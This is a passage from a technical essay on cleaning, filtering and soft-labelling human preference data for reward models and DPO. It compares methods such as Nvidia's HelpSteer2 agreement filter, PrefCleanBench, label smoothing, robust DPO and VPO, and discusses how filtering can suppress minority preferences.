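Nvidia trained on 6,766 of the remaining comparisons and kept 352 for validation.

In the running example of five raters, step 2 drops the −3 and leaves three +1s. These span 0 points, so the comparison passes the remaining steps and counts as a unanimous slight preference for B. It would still pass if two raters had entered −3.

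### Why kappa rises whatever the raters do

Steps 3 and 5 together leave only comparisons in which all the remaining scores favour the same response. If three scores fall on both sides of the scale but span no more than 2 points, each must be −1 or +1, so their average rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues take the final kappa as a sign that the data are reliable, but by the last row of the table, raters can differ only over how much better the winner is.

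If three raters picked one of the six grades at random, their raw kappa would be 0. The filter would keep the quarter of comparisons on which all three chose the same side by chance. On those, the average squared difference between two raters would be 4/3, compared with 28/3 when their grades are shuffled across comparisons, so kappa would be 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Stopping after step 3 would give 0.83. Nvidia reported 0.878 and 0.843 at the same two points.

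Nvidia's raters clearly weren't choosing at random, since their raw kappa was 0.489 and about 70% of their comparisons were kept. We can learn very little about the raters from the final kappa.

The survival rate is also less informative when there are more raters. If none of five scores is 0, at least three fall on the same side of 0, and three scores on the same side never span more than 2 points. Step 3 therefore can't remove a comparison with five usable scores, however strongly the raters disagree. If five raters clicked at random, more than 90% of their comparisons would pass the whole filter. In HelpSteer2, Nvidia added a fourth and fifth rater where the first three disagreed, so step 3 is least able to remove the comparisons that caused that disagreement.

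The problem extends beyond Nvidia. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that developers reach high agreement scores by removing raters or labels that diverge, then mistake the result for data quality. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports such a result more cautiously. One of its three annotators had labelled few of the items. Filtering the items raised agreement between the other two from 0.38 to 0.49 (1 is perfect), although neither had changed a label. The researchers could not separate the effect of the missing labels from that of selecting different items, so they declined to present the higher figure as corrected agreement.

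### What Nvidia gained by filtering

Training without the filter gives better evidence that it helps. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners. The model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7%. Keeping the comparisons with a wide spread lowered the score to 92.7%, and averaging all the scores instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3%.

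These are small gains on a high score, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model. The test also favours the filter, because many of its comparisons set correct code against incorrect code, or a correct mathematical answer against a wrong one, and a rater who dissents on these is usually mistaken. A reward model that had lost a minority's view of a contested question would lose few points. In the later *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia call RewardBench no longer relevant for the best reward models, because scores are close to the maximum and some of the preferred responses can be recognised by their formatting.

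Nvidia's reasons for dropping comparisons also mix different causes of disagreement. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper, which reuses the spread rule, explains that a wide spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, and only the second is an error. In step 5, Nvidia treats an average near zero as a low-confidence preference, but its instructions told raters to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal taste. So three raters who enter −1, −1 and +1 may each be sure of their preference.

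### Comparing thirteen cleaning methods

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) presents PrefCleanBench, the broadest comparison of filters so far. It tests 13 methods on four datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some methods use GPT-4o to judge which response is better, some use reward models, and others use rules of thumb about the prompt or response. Several come in two versions, one that removes suspect comparisons and one that swaps the winner and loser.

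Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored both models' responses. GPT-4o also compared their responses to 200 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

The most successful method removed a comparison if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The table compares its average reward with that of two related methods.

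| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip | Unanimous vote, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.28 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 3.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.21 |

With majority-vote removal, GPT-4o judged the new model at least as good as the original on 65% to 77% of prompts. These rates slightly overstate the method's benefit because they count ties in the new model's favor. If two models were equally good and the judge called 20% of prompts a tie, the rate would be 60%, not 50%.

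Cleaning lowered average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of 13 methods and four datasets. On UltraFeedback only three methods raised it, one of them by 0.005. A unanimous vote removes only comparisons that a majority vote would also remove, and these should be the clearest mistakes. Yet the last column of the table shows that on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing them cut average reward by almost half, while removing the larger set chosen by majority vote raised it by a third. This reversal suggests that chance differences between training runs, or something else unrelated to label quality, account for part of these scores.

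Majority-vote removal also worked fairly well with other training algorithms and base models. Yeh and Li repeated it with seven other algorithms, and when the DPO results are included, it raised average reward in 30 of 32 cases. With four other base models, it raised average reward in 11 of 16 cases, and three of the five failures were on HelpSteer2. This suggests that removal helps less when the data were carefully collected.

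### Removing against flipping

Five of the methods have one version that removes comparisons and another that flips them. Removing gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of 20 cases, and flipping beat leaving the data unchanged in only 3 of 20.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a method flags 100 labels, and 60 of them are in fact right. Training on them unchanged gives 60 pushes in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, a net gain of 20. Flipping them gives a net loss of 20, and removing them gives 0. Flipping helps only if most of the flagged labels are wrong.

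Wrong labels can't fully explain why removal helps. If they did, removing flagged comparisons would always rank between leaving them alone and flipping their labels, but majority-vote removal was the best of the three on all four datasets. Removal also eliminates the noise from labels that are right about half the time. Yeh and Li found a further reason when they read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged comparisons from HelpSteer2. Many flagged prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests to describe products without any information about them. The responses were generic or invented, and neither label would have made such a comparison useful.

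Another reason is that Yeh and Li trained each model to imitate the chosen responses in its dataset before DPO. Removing a comparison therefore also removes a response that the model would have copied, while flipping one makes the model copy the response that raters rejected. This effect would matter most in a safety dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses may be harmful, and flipping did the most damage there. Someone who trains only a reward model might see a smaller difference.

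### How much to remove

One method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself, averages their reward gaps, and removes the comparisons where the chosen response leads by least or trails by most. The developer has to choose the percentage. Yeh and Li tried four, with these average rewards:

| Dataset | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
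| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

They conclude that the best share to discard is between 20% and 30%, which roughly matches earlier estimates of the noise in Anthropic-HH. The table doesn't support a general rule. On UltraFeedback, every further cut made the model worse, and on HelpSteer2, a 10% cut did the most harm and a 40% cut did slightly better than none. Another method, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, gave its best average reward at 10% on three of the four datasets. A developer would have to test several percentages, ideally comparing each with random removal of the same amount of data.

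### Two limits of the evidence

Yeh and Li define cleaning as separating reliable data from unreliable data, where a label is unreliable if the response it rejects is actually better. This definition works for mathematical answers. But if 60% of raters want a chatbot to refuse a request and 40% want it to help, neither label is a mistake, and the definition doesn't cover the comparison. Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for checking preference labels, so they can't measure how many good comparisons a method discards.

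The other limit is that the effect of cleaning by the committee of six reward models is measured with another reward model, which may share the committee's biases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the leaderboard from which Yeh and Li picked their committee, descended from the same base model or had very similar training data. If the committee scores long answers higher, it will remove comparisons in which raters preferred short ones. The trained model will then write longer answers, and a grader with the same bias will score them higher.

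Some evidence counts against this worry. GPT-4o served as both a cleaner and a judge, but it did not favour the models trained on data it had cleaned. When it removed comparisons from HelpSteer2, it later judged the resulting model at least as good as the original on only 47% of prompts. Yeh and Li also checked GPT-4o against human judgment on 50 prompts and found high agreement, but that check covered one cleaning method on one dataset and did not test the reward model that produced the average scores. The two graders sometimes give opposite results. With the CPO training algorithm, majority-vote removal on HelpSteer2 had a win-or-tie rate of 70.5% when judged by GPT-4o, while average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

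Developers already use such filters to remove more comparisons than people could read. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million, selecting most of them by agreement with their reward models and AI judges. People verified labels only in an early stage that produced about a million comparisons. The resulting reward models did very well on seven benchmarks, so the method finds useful data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also recommends filtering by reward, after finding that a reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most categories of task. But such disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

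### Keeping only clear preferences

A developer can also discard comparisons in which the two responses differ little and keep the rest. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH and used it to measure the difference in reward between the two responses in each comparison. They then trained a second reward model on only the comparisons with the largest differences. They used the absolute difference, so the filter keeps comparisons on which the first model strongly disagrees with the rater, even though the rater may have made a mistake.

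One argument for dropping close calls is that a single vote for B sets the target to 1 no matter how many people would prefer B. The slope of the loss is then off by 0.4 if 60% would prefer B, but by only 0.05 if 95% would. Dropping close calls removes the comparisons for which a target of 1 is most misleading.

To check whether small gaps mark close calls, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 comparisons 12 times each. Among the fifth of comparisons with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the original label less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, it gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half, and it agreed with the label 83% of the time.

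The filter improved the trained models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the one raters had chosen, with each method using the share of the data that worked best for it.

| Model | All data | Random selection | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |
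| Llama 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90% kept) | 73.6% (60% kept) |

Keeping the comparisons with the largest gaps beat even the best random selection by 6 to 11 points, although choosing the best share of data to keep after seeing the results favours both methods. Performance tended to peak when Lin and colleagues kept 50% to 60% of the data. They attribute the drop when they kept less to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

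The reward models themselves picked the preferred response about as often as before, but the average probability they assigned to it rose because their reward gaps grew. Doubling every gap has the same effect in reinforcement learning as halving the drift penalty, so a weaker penalty might produce some of the improvement without discarding any comparisons.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite selection. It keeps the comparisons with small gaps because the model has most to learn from them. With a target of 1, the loss has a slope of −0.5 at a gap of 0 and only −0.05 at a gap of 3, so a close comparison moves the model about ten times as much. This helps only if the label is right. When Lin and colleagues tried keeping the smallest gaps in Anthropic-HH, their reward models fell below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.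 Close comparisons are probably more useful in a dataset with careful labels than in one where a single hurried rater labeled each pair.

### What filtering does to contested topics

Discarding comparisons on which raters disagree removes more data from some subjects than from others. Suppose half of a dataset is about mathematics, where each rater picks the better response 95% of the time. The other half is about requests that a chatbot might refuse, where 60% of raters favour refusing. Three raters judge each comparison, and Nvidia's filter keeps only those on which all three agree.

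| | Mathematics | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that survive | 86% | 28% |
| Share of the dataset before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the dataset after filtering | 75% | 25% |
| Majority's share of the labels before filtering | 95% | 60% |
| Majority's share of the labels after filtering | 99.99% | 77% |

The refusal comparisons that remain are also more one-sided. Requiring a unanimous vote of three cubes the odds, from 1.5 to 3.4, so the reward gap triples from 0.41 to 1.22. Refusals would make up half as large a share of the training data, and the finished model would greatly overestimate how much people agree about them.

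This would matter little if most dissenting votes were mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested that possibility on posts that raters had labelled either hateful or merely offensive, highlighting the words that justified their choice. In 73.1% of pairs of raters who chose different labels, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters seem to have noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The test isn't conclusive, since a careless rater would probably highlight the most obvious slur too, but it makes simple misreading less likely. Models trained on the data gave the majority's label to about 70% of the disputed posts.

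Filtering by reward model has a similar effect when the reward model reflects some people's opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial subjects. A committee of such models would flag those groups' labels more often, even if the raters had made no mistakes.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps the comparisons that Yeh and Li's committee would discard as unreliable. To train a reward model for a minority group, it removes the group's comparisons that a general reward model agrees with and keeps those it disagrees with, treating them as distinctive of the group. Neither method distinguishes a distinctive preference from a careless click, so mistakes will also make up a larger share of the minority reward model's training data.

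Removing raters instead of comparisons carries the same risk. In the work on inconsistent ratings discussed earlier, dropping inconsistent raters made the majority's verdicts on harm stricter. A strict consistency threshold would also exclude most of the raters in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median rater in that dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the pairs of near-identical prompts and responses that they had rated.

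### When to filter, and how to check the result

Some comparisons should get a weight of 0, such as those where the rater misread the scale, a response was cut off, or the prompt asked for a summary of a document that wasn't there. Raters may also have no reason to prefer one reply to a greeting over another. Results from Nvidia and from Yeh and Li both suggest that training on such comparisons makes models worse.

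The safest filters don't use raters' votes. *Hidden Consensus*, a study that set out to preserve disagreement, still removed prompts whose scenario contradicted itself or made no factual sense, along with prompts that lacked a full set of answers. Neither rule depended on which responses people accepted, so neither favoured one side. A developer can apply such filters first and see how much disagreement remains before removing any data because raters disagreed.

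For filters that do use the votes, a developer can keep the process honest by doing the following:

1. Log every removal, with the rule that caused it, the original scores and the raters' identities. The log should include single votes as well as whole comparisons. In the running example no comparison disappears, but two of the five votes do, and one of them is a strong objection.

2. Compare removal rates by topic and by group of raters. With 500 comparisons on each of two topics, a difference between 10% and 15% is more than twice its standard error. For groups of raters, the more useful figure is the share of their votes that the filter drops. A higher rate isn't proof of bias, since one topic may simply have worse prompts, but it shows where to read a sample. Lin and colleagues avoided one imbalance by filtering so that the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons stayed the same.

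3. Set aside a random sample before filtering, and test the reward model on the removed comparisons in it as well as on the kept ones. The developer should score the model against each rater's answer, not the majority's, and train a second model on a random selection of the same size for comparison. If accuracy improves on the kept comparisons and falls on the removed ones, the filter may have traded one set of preferences for another.

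4. Send about 200 removed comparisons to new raters, several for each. Where the new raters agree, the original disagreement was probably a mistake, and the developer can restore the comparison with the corrected label. Where they find the prompt unclear, it should stay out. Where they split in the same way as the first raters, the disagreement is real, and a soft label describes it better than a weight of 0.

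## Setting how certain each label is

A developer who keeps a contested comparison still has to choose its target. Suppose four raters split 4–0 on one comparison and 3–1 on another. Majority vote gives both a target of 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. A soft label, which is a target strictly between 0 and 1, makes the best gap finite. Developers get soft labels in three ways, which make different assumptions about why a label might be wrong.

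Uniform smoothing moves every target by the same amount, for example from 1 to 0.9. This assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the prompt or how many raters agreed. With vote shares, the target is the fraction of raters who chose the label, so a 3–1 vote becomes 0.75. This makes sense even if no rater is wrong, but the raters have to resemble the people the developer cares about, and there have to be enough of them to measure the split. Model-estimated doubt uses models trained on the same data to set the target, and assumes a label is doubtful if it contradicts the pattern in the other labels.

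| Rule | 4–0 vote: target and gap | 3–1 vote: target and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1, no finite gap | 1, no finite gap |
| Majority label, smoothed by 0.1 | 0.9, gap 2.20 | 0.9, gap 2.20 |
| Vote share | 1, no finite gap | 0.75, gap 1.10 |
| Vote share, smoothed by 0.1 | 0.9, gap 2.20 | 0.70, gap 0.85 |

Smoothing the majority label gives both comparisons the same gap. If a quarter of people really prefer the losing response in the 3–1 comparison, its gap is twice as large as it should be.

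### Why separate labels add up to a vote share

Entering each rater's answer as a separate comparison gives the same result as computing a share, apart from the weight, and the proof is short. Write $\ell(d) = -\ln\sigma(d)$ for the loss on a label that favours B. Because $1-\sigma(d) = \sigma(-d)$, the loss on a label that favours A is $\ell(-d)$. If $k$ of $n$ raters prefer B, the separate losses add up to

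$$k\,\ell(d) + (n-k)\,\ell(-d) = n\left[\frac{k}{n}\,\ell(d) + \Bigl(1-\frac{k}{n}\Bigr)\ell(-d)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the loss for one comparison with a target of $k/n$. The equation holds at every gap $d$, so the slopes of its two sides also match. The factor $n$ is a weight, and dividing each label's weight by $n$ removes it.

Entering every answer separately gives more weight to comparisons with more raters, and this can matter. Nvidia used extra raters for contested HelpSteer2 comparisons, so some of these would get five thirds of the weight of comparisons on which raters agreed, which few developers would choose deliberately. The proof also assumes no margins, because a margin changes sign with the rater's answer.

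### Smoothing labels that already disagree

With one rater per comparison there is no share to compute, so uniform smoothing is the obvious tool. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, work out where it leads. If a share $p$ of people prefer B and the developer smooths each person's label by $\alpha$, training settles on a probability of

$$p + \alpha - 2p\alpha.$$

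For $p = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.70, so the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Disagreement already appears in the data as contrary labels, and smoothing counts some of it twice.

Smoothing can still help, because a model may memorise individual labels instead of pooling similar comparisons, and one vote is a poor estimate of the share of people who prefer a response. Huang, Sharma and Mao calculate the smoothing rate that brings the gradient from one label closest, in squared error, to the gradient from the true share. This rate is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true share, so any fixed rate is right for only one level of agreement. The best rate is 0.18 when 90% of people agree, 0.375 when 75% agree and 0.5 for an even split.

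### Conservative and robust DPO

Conservative DPO and robust DPO both assume that each rater has the correct label in mind, but that it gets flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of what the comparison is about. Eric Mitchell described conservative DPO in a 2023 note. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) also derived it in *Provably Robust DPO*, where they introduced robust DPO.

Under this story, the probability of seeing a label for B is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)$. The natural loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. (Christiano and colleagues' assumption of 10% random answers is this loss with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, since half of all random answers are right by luck.) The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the natural loss is at most

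$$L_{\text{conservative}}(d) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d).$$

This upper bound is conservative DPO. It is also exactly label smoothing, with a target of $1-\varepsilon$ for every label.

Robust DPO comes from a stricter requirement, that the loss on flipped data should equal the loss on clean data on average. Suppose the loss for an observed B is $a\,\ell(d)+b\,\ell(-d)$, and the correct label is B. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the developer sees B, and with probability $\varepsilon$ sees A, for which the two terms swap places. The average equals the clean loss $\ell(d)$ if

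$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon a = 0.$$

Solving these gives

$$L_{\text{robust}}(d) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, conservative DPO replaces a target of 1 with 0.9, while robust DPO, because of the minus sign, replaces it with 1.125. The loss can still be computed, although 1.125 isn't a probability. It moves the model toward the labeled preference more strongly than ordinary DPO does, to compensate for the effect of incorrect labels.

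Suppose 90% of people prefer B, and a tenth of all labels then flip at random. B's share of the labels is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$, or 82%. A model that pools similar comparisons would learn these gaps with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Loss | Probability learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| Robust DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Robust DPO recovers the original 90%. Conservative DPO moves further away from it, because it adds 10% doubt to labels that already contain 10% errors, but it does stop a single label from pushing the gap past 2.20. Robust DPO has no such limit. At a gap of 3, ordinary DPO still pushes a matching label's gap up with a force of 0.05, conservative DPO pushes it down with the same force, and robust DPO pushes it up with a force of 0.17. A model that memorises its labels will therefore overfit faster with robust DPO.

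The correction also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues find that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO does on clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

The researchers tested the losses on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the correct labels and then flipping 40% of them at random. They also used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without added flips. The review column shows the average score from the classifier, and the other two columns show the improvement in win rate over the starting model.

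| Loss | Reviews, 40% flipped | Anthropic data, GPT-2 large | Anthropic data, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.88 | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

DPO trained on unflipped reviews also scored 0.99, so robust DPO recovered all the lost performance. But the experiment introduced errors in exactly the way the loss assumes. The Anthropic results are more relevant to real data but less decisive. The researchers tried four values of $\varepsilon$ with robust DPO and used the best one, 0.1, for both robust and conservative DPO.

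### When no label has flipped

Suppose that 60% of raters want a chatbot to refuse a request, 40% want it to help, and nobody makes a mistake. The correct probability is 0.60, which is a log-odds gap of 0.41. Robust DPO turns an observed share $s$ into $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed rate of flipped labels.

| Assumed flip rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
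|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58, gap 0.32 | 0.625, gap 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.54, gap 0.16 | 0.75, gap 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.52, gap 0.08 | 1, no finite gap |

Conservative DPO understates the majority's lead, while robust DPO overstates it. Once the assumed flip rate reaches the minority's share, robust DPO treats every dissenting vote as an error. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this happens to a minority of one rater in ten. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rates between 0.05 and 0.2 because raters "disagree, make mistakes, and sometimes flip" labels, but the assumption behind the loss fits only the mistakes and flips, not the disagreements.

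Raters' systematic habits also don't fit the assumption that labels flip at random. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example of a rater who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They prove that one-sided errors are equivalent to random flips at the average rate. For robust DPO, this equivalence helps only if the model can't tell which system wrote which response. Suppose each system's response is better half the time, and raters wrongly pick GPT-4's in 40% of the cases where GPT-3's is better. The average flip rate is 20%. Correcting for that rate trains the model to give GPT-3's better responses only a 0.67 probability of being preferred, but to widen the gap without limit when GPT-4's are better, so the bias towards GPT-4 remains.

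### One vote to nil and ten to nil

A vote share of 1 can come from a single rater or from ten. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO* (Vote-based Preference Optimization), separate these cases with a standard Bayesian estimate. Before seeing any votes, they describe B's true share of support by a Beta$(c,c)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half and perfectly flat when $c = 1$. After $v_B$ votes for B and $v_A$ for A, the distribution becomes Beta$(v_B+c,\ v_A+c)$. They use its average as the target:

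$$q = \frac{v_B+c}{v_A+v_B+2c}.$$

This amounts to adding $c$ imaginary votes to each side before taking the share. With $c = 1$, the value Cho and colleagues found best, the targets are:

| Votes | Vote share | VPO target | Gap with VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| 10–0 | 1 | 11/12 | 2.40 |

The 1–0 and 3–1 votes get the same target, which is reasonable because a single vote is weak evidence and one of the four voters in the 3–1 case disagreed.

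If every comparison has only one rater, every target is 2/3 or 1/3, so VPO is the same as uniform smoothing at a rate of one third and has the same drawback. If 75% of people prefer B and each comparison gets one vote, a model that pools the comparisons will learn a probability of 0.58 for B instead of 0.75, and a gap of 0.34 instead of 1.10. VPO is most useful when the number of votes varies a lot between comparisons. A developer who has a few hundred comparisons with many raters each can estimate $c$ from them, instead of assuming that every level of support is equally likely.

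### A test on Reddit votes

Cho and colleagues trained on comments from Reddit, using the comments' scores as votes. Under a post about halving the sugar in a cheesecake, comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary DPO gives the 15–14 pair a target of 1, just like the 101–9 pair. VPO gives them 0.52 and 0.91. (These aren't quite votes between two responses, since a reader can upvote both, and a score is upvotes minus downvotes plus one.)

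Because the disagreement came from readers rather than artificially flipped labels, this is a useful test of conservative and robust DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose each trained model's response over its starting model's on 805 general prompts, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Training | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, 0.1 | 51.6% | 35.0% |
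| Conservative DPO, 0.3 | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Robust DPO, 0.1 | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Robust DPO, 0.3 | 49.9% | 26.6% |
| VPO | 57.1% | 55.4% |

On Pythia, both noise-aware losses did worse than ordinary DPO. On LLaMA, ordinary DPO made the model much worse than it was before training, and smoothing by 0.3 prevented nearly all of that decline. The cause was probably overfitting, since LLaMA's reward gap kept growing during DPO training but levelled off with VPO. Robust DPO's extra push would make the overfitting worse, and its scores were the lowest. However, the researchers had to write their own code for robust DPO, so a bug may also have lowered its scores.

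The gain from using the vote counts looks modest. VPO beat ordinary DPO by about one point on Pythia, which is within the margin of error. On LLaMA it beat uniform smoothing, which ignores the vote counts, by 3.3 points, but smoothing had already gained 19.

### Asking reward models which labels to doubt

When each comparison has only one vote, a developer can use the rest of the dataset to estimate how certain the label is. Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University (a different group from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia) made an influential early attempt in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders. For each comparison, they averaged the ten models' reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses and called this average the preference strength.

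Preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training data, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the label. In one case, with a strength of −5.86, a user asked how to study efficiently and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice. To check the measure, the researchers sorted validation data by strength and compared the labels with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4's choices matched 16% of labels in the lowest-strength group of 500, 54% where strength was near zero, and 96% in the highest-strength group.

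They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The weakest fifth taught models to do worse than guessing, and the next fifth left them at about 50% accuracy. The rest helped, although the strongest tenth led to overfitting. This suggested a different treatment for each band:

- For the weakest tenth, flipping the labels or smoothing them made accuracy on validation data more stable.
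- For the strongest tenth, soft labels slowed the overfitting, and worked best in combination with a margin.
- For the whole dataset, a margin equal to the preference strength improved accuracy. (The printed formula has the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, later replaced the bands with one formula, which sets the target to $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the preference strength. The loss is lowest when the new reward model's gap equals $\hat\mu$, so the model learns to copy the average of the ten. The study question gets a target of 0.003, which nearly flips the label. A comparison between two nearly identical questions about a running routine has a strength of 0.0027 and gets a target of 0.50.

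The table shows wins, ties and losses against ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts of each kind, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 |
| Weakest tenth flipped | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Flipped, with margins | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 |
| Soft labels from preference strength | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 |

The harmlessness gains are far too large to be chance, but the helpfulness gains are small or absent. Wang and colleagues at Fudan suggest that the labels on harmful prompts were noisier. Or raters may have disagreed about when a chatbot should refuse, and flipping may have changed the dissenters' labels to favor the responses that GPT-4 rates higher. Flipping did much worse in Yeh and Li's later comparison of cleaning methods.

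Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that it is unrealistic to assume labels are flipped at a fixed rate, because errors depend on what raters are reading. During training, their method estimates the probability that each comparison's label is flipped, using the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the current reward gap. If that probability exceeds one half, training favors the response that the label marked as worse. The method assumes that a single "human intention model" underlies all the labels and that errors come from outside causes such as distraction or tampering. If a minority's votes are predictable from the same three features, the method can't distinguish them from errors, and training can count them for the other side.

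### Recent alternatives and a confusion of names

Robust DPO needs a flip rate, which developers rarely know. Nishimori and colleagues avoid needing one by using symmetric losses, whose values at $d$ and $-d$ always add up to the same constant $K$. If $h(d)$ is such a loss, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ turn its average into $(1-2\varepsilon)\,h(d)+\varepsilon K$, which has its minimum in the same place at any flip rate below one half. The drawback is that a genuine 60/40 split gives an average loss of $0.2\,h(d)$ plus a constant, which is lowest at the same gap as after a unanimous vote.

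*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that adding noise to the preferences sometimes improved performance, which the researchers attribute to reduced overfitting. So a better score after smoothing doesn't show that the original labels were wrong.

The names are also used inconsistently. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative loss, with its plus sign, rDPO, which is the usual abbreviation for robust DPO. *DARC* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a method that trains against the worst case within a range of possible targets. If a developer reports only "rDPO with a rate of 0.1", readers can't tell whether the targets became softer or sharper.

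### When the rate decides how much a minority counts

When nearly everyone would agree on the right label, as with arithmetic, the smoothing rate is a technical setting that mainly controls overfitting, much like the number of training steps. The developer can try several rates and keep the one whose model best predicts fresh answers. The test should use individual raters' answers, because majority labels will favour a rate that is too low.

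On contested questions, the rate can change what the finished model writes. Take the 60/40 split over refusing, and suppose that the starting model was equally likely to refuse or help. The best attainable model multiplies those odds by $e^{d/\beta}$. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the same votes lead to very different behaviour:

| Training | Gap | How often the model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, 0.3 | 0.16 | 1 time in 6 |
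| Vote share | 0.41 | 1 time in 59 |
| Robust DPO, 0.3 | 1.10 | 1 time in 59,000 |

Real training won't match these figures exactly, but it should shift responses in the same direction. Even when the vote share is accurate, the minority gets 40% of the responses only if $\beta = 1$. Choosing a row means deciding how often the minority should get the answer it prefers, and we can't make that decision by measuring rater error.

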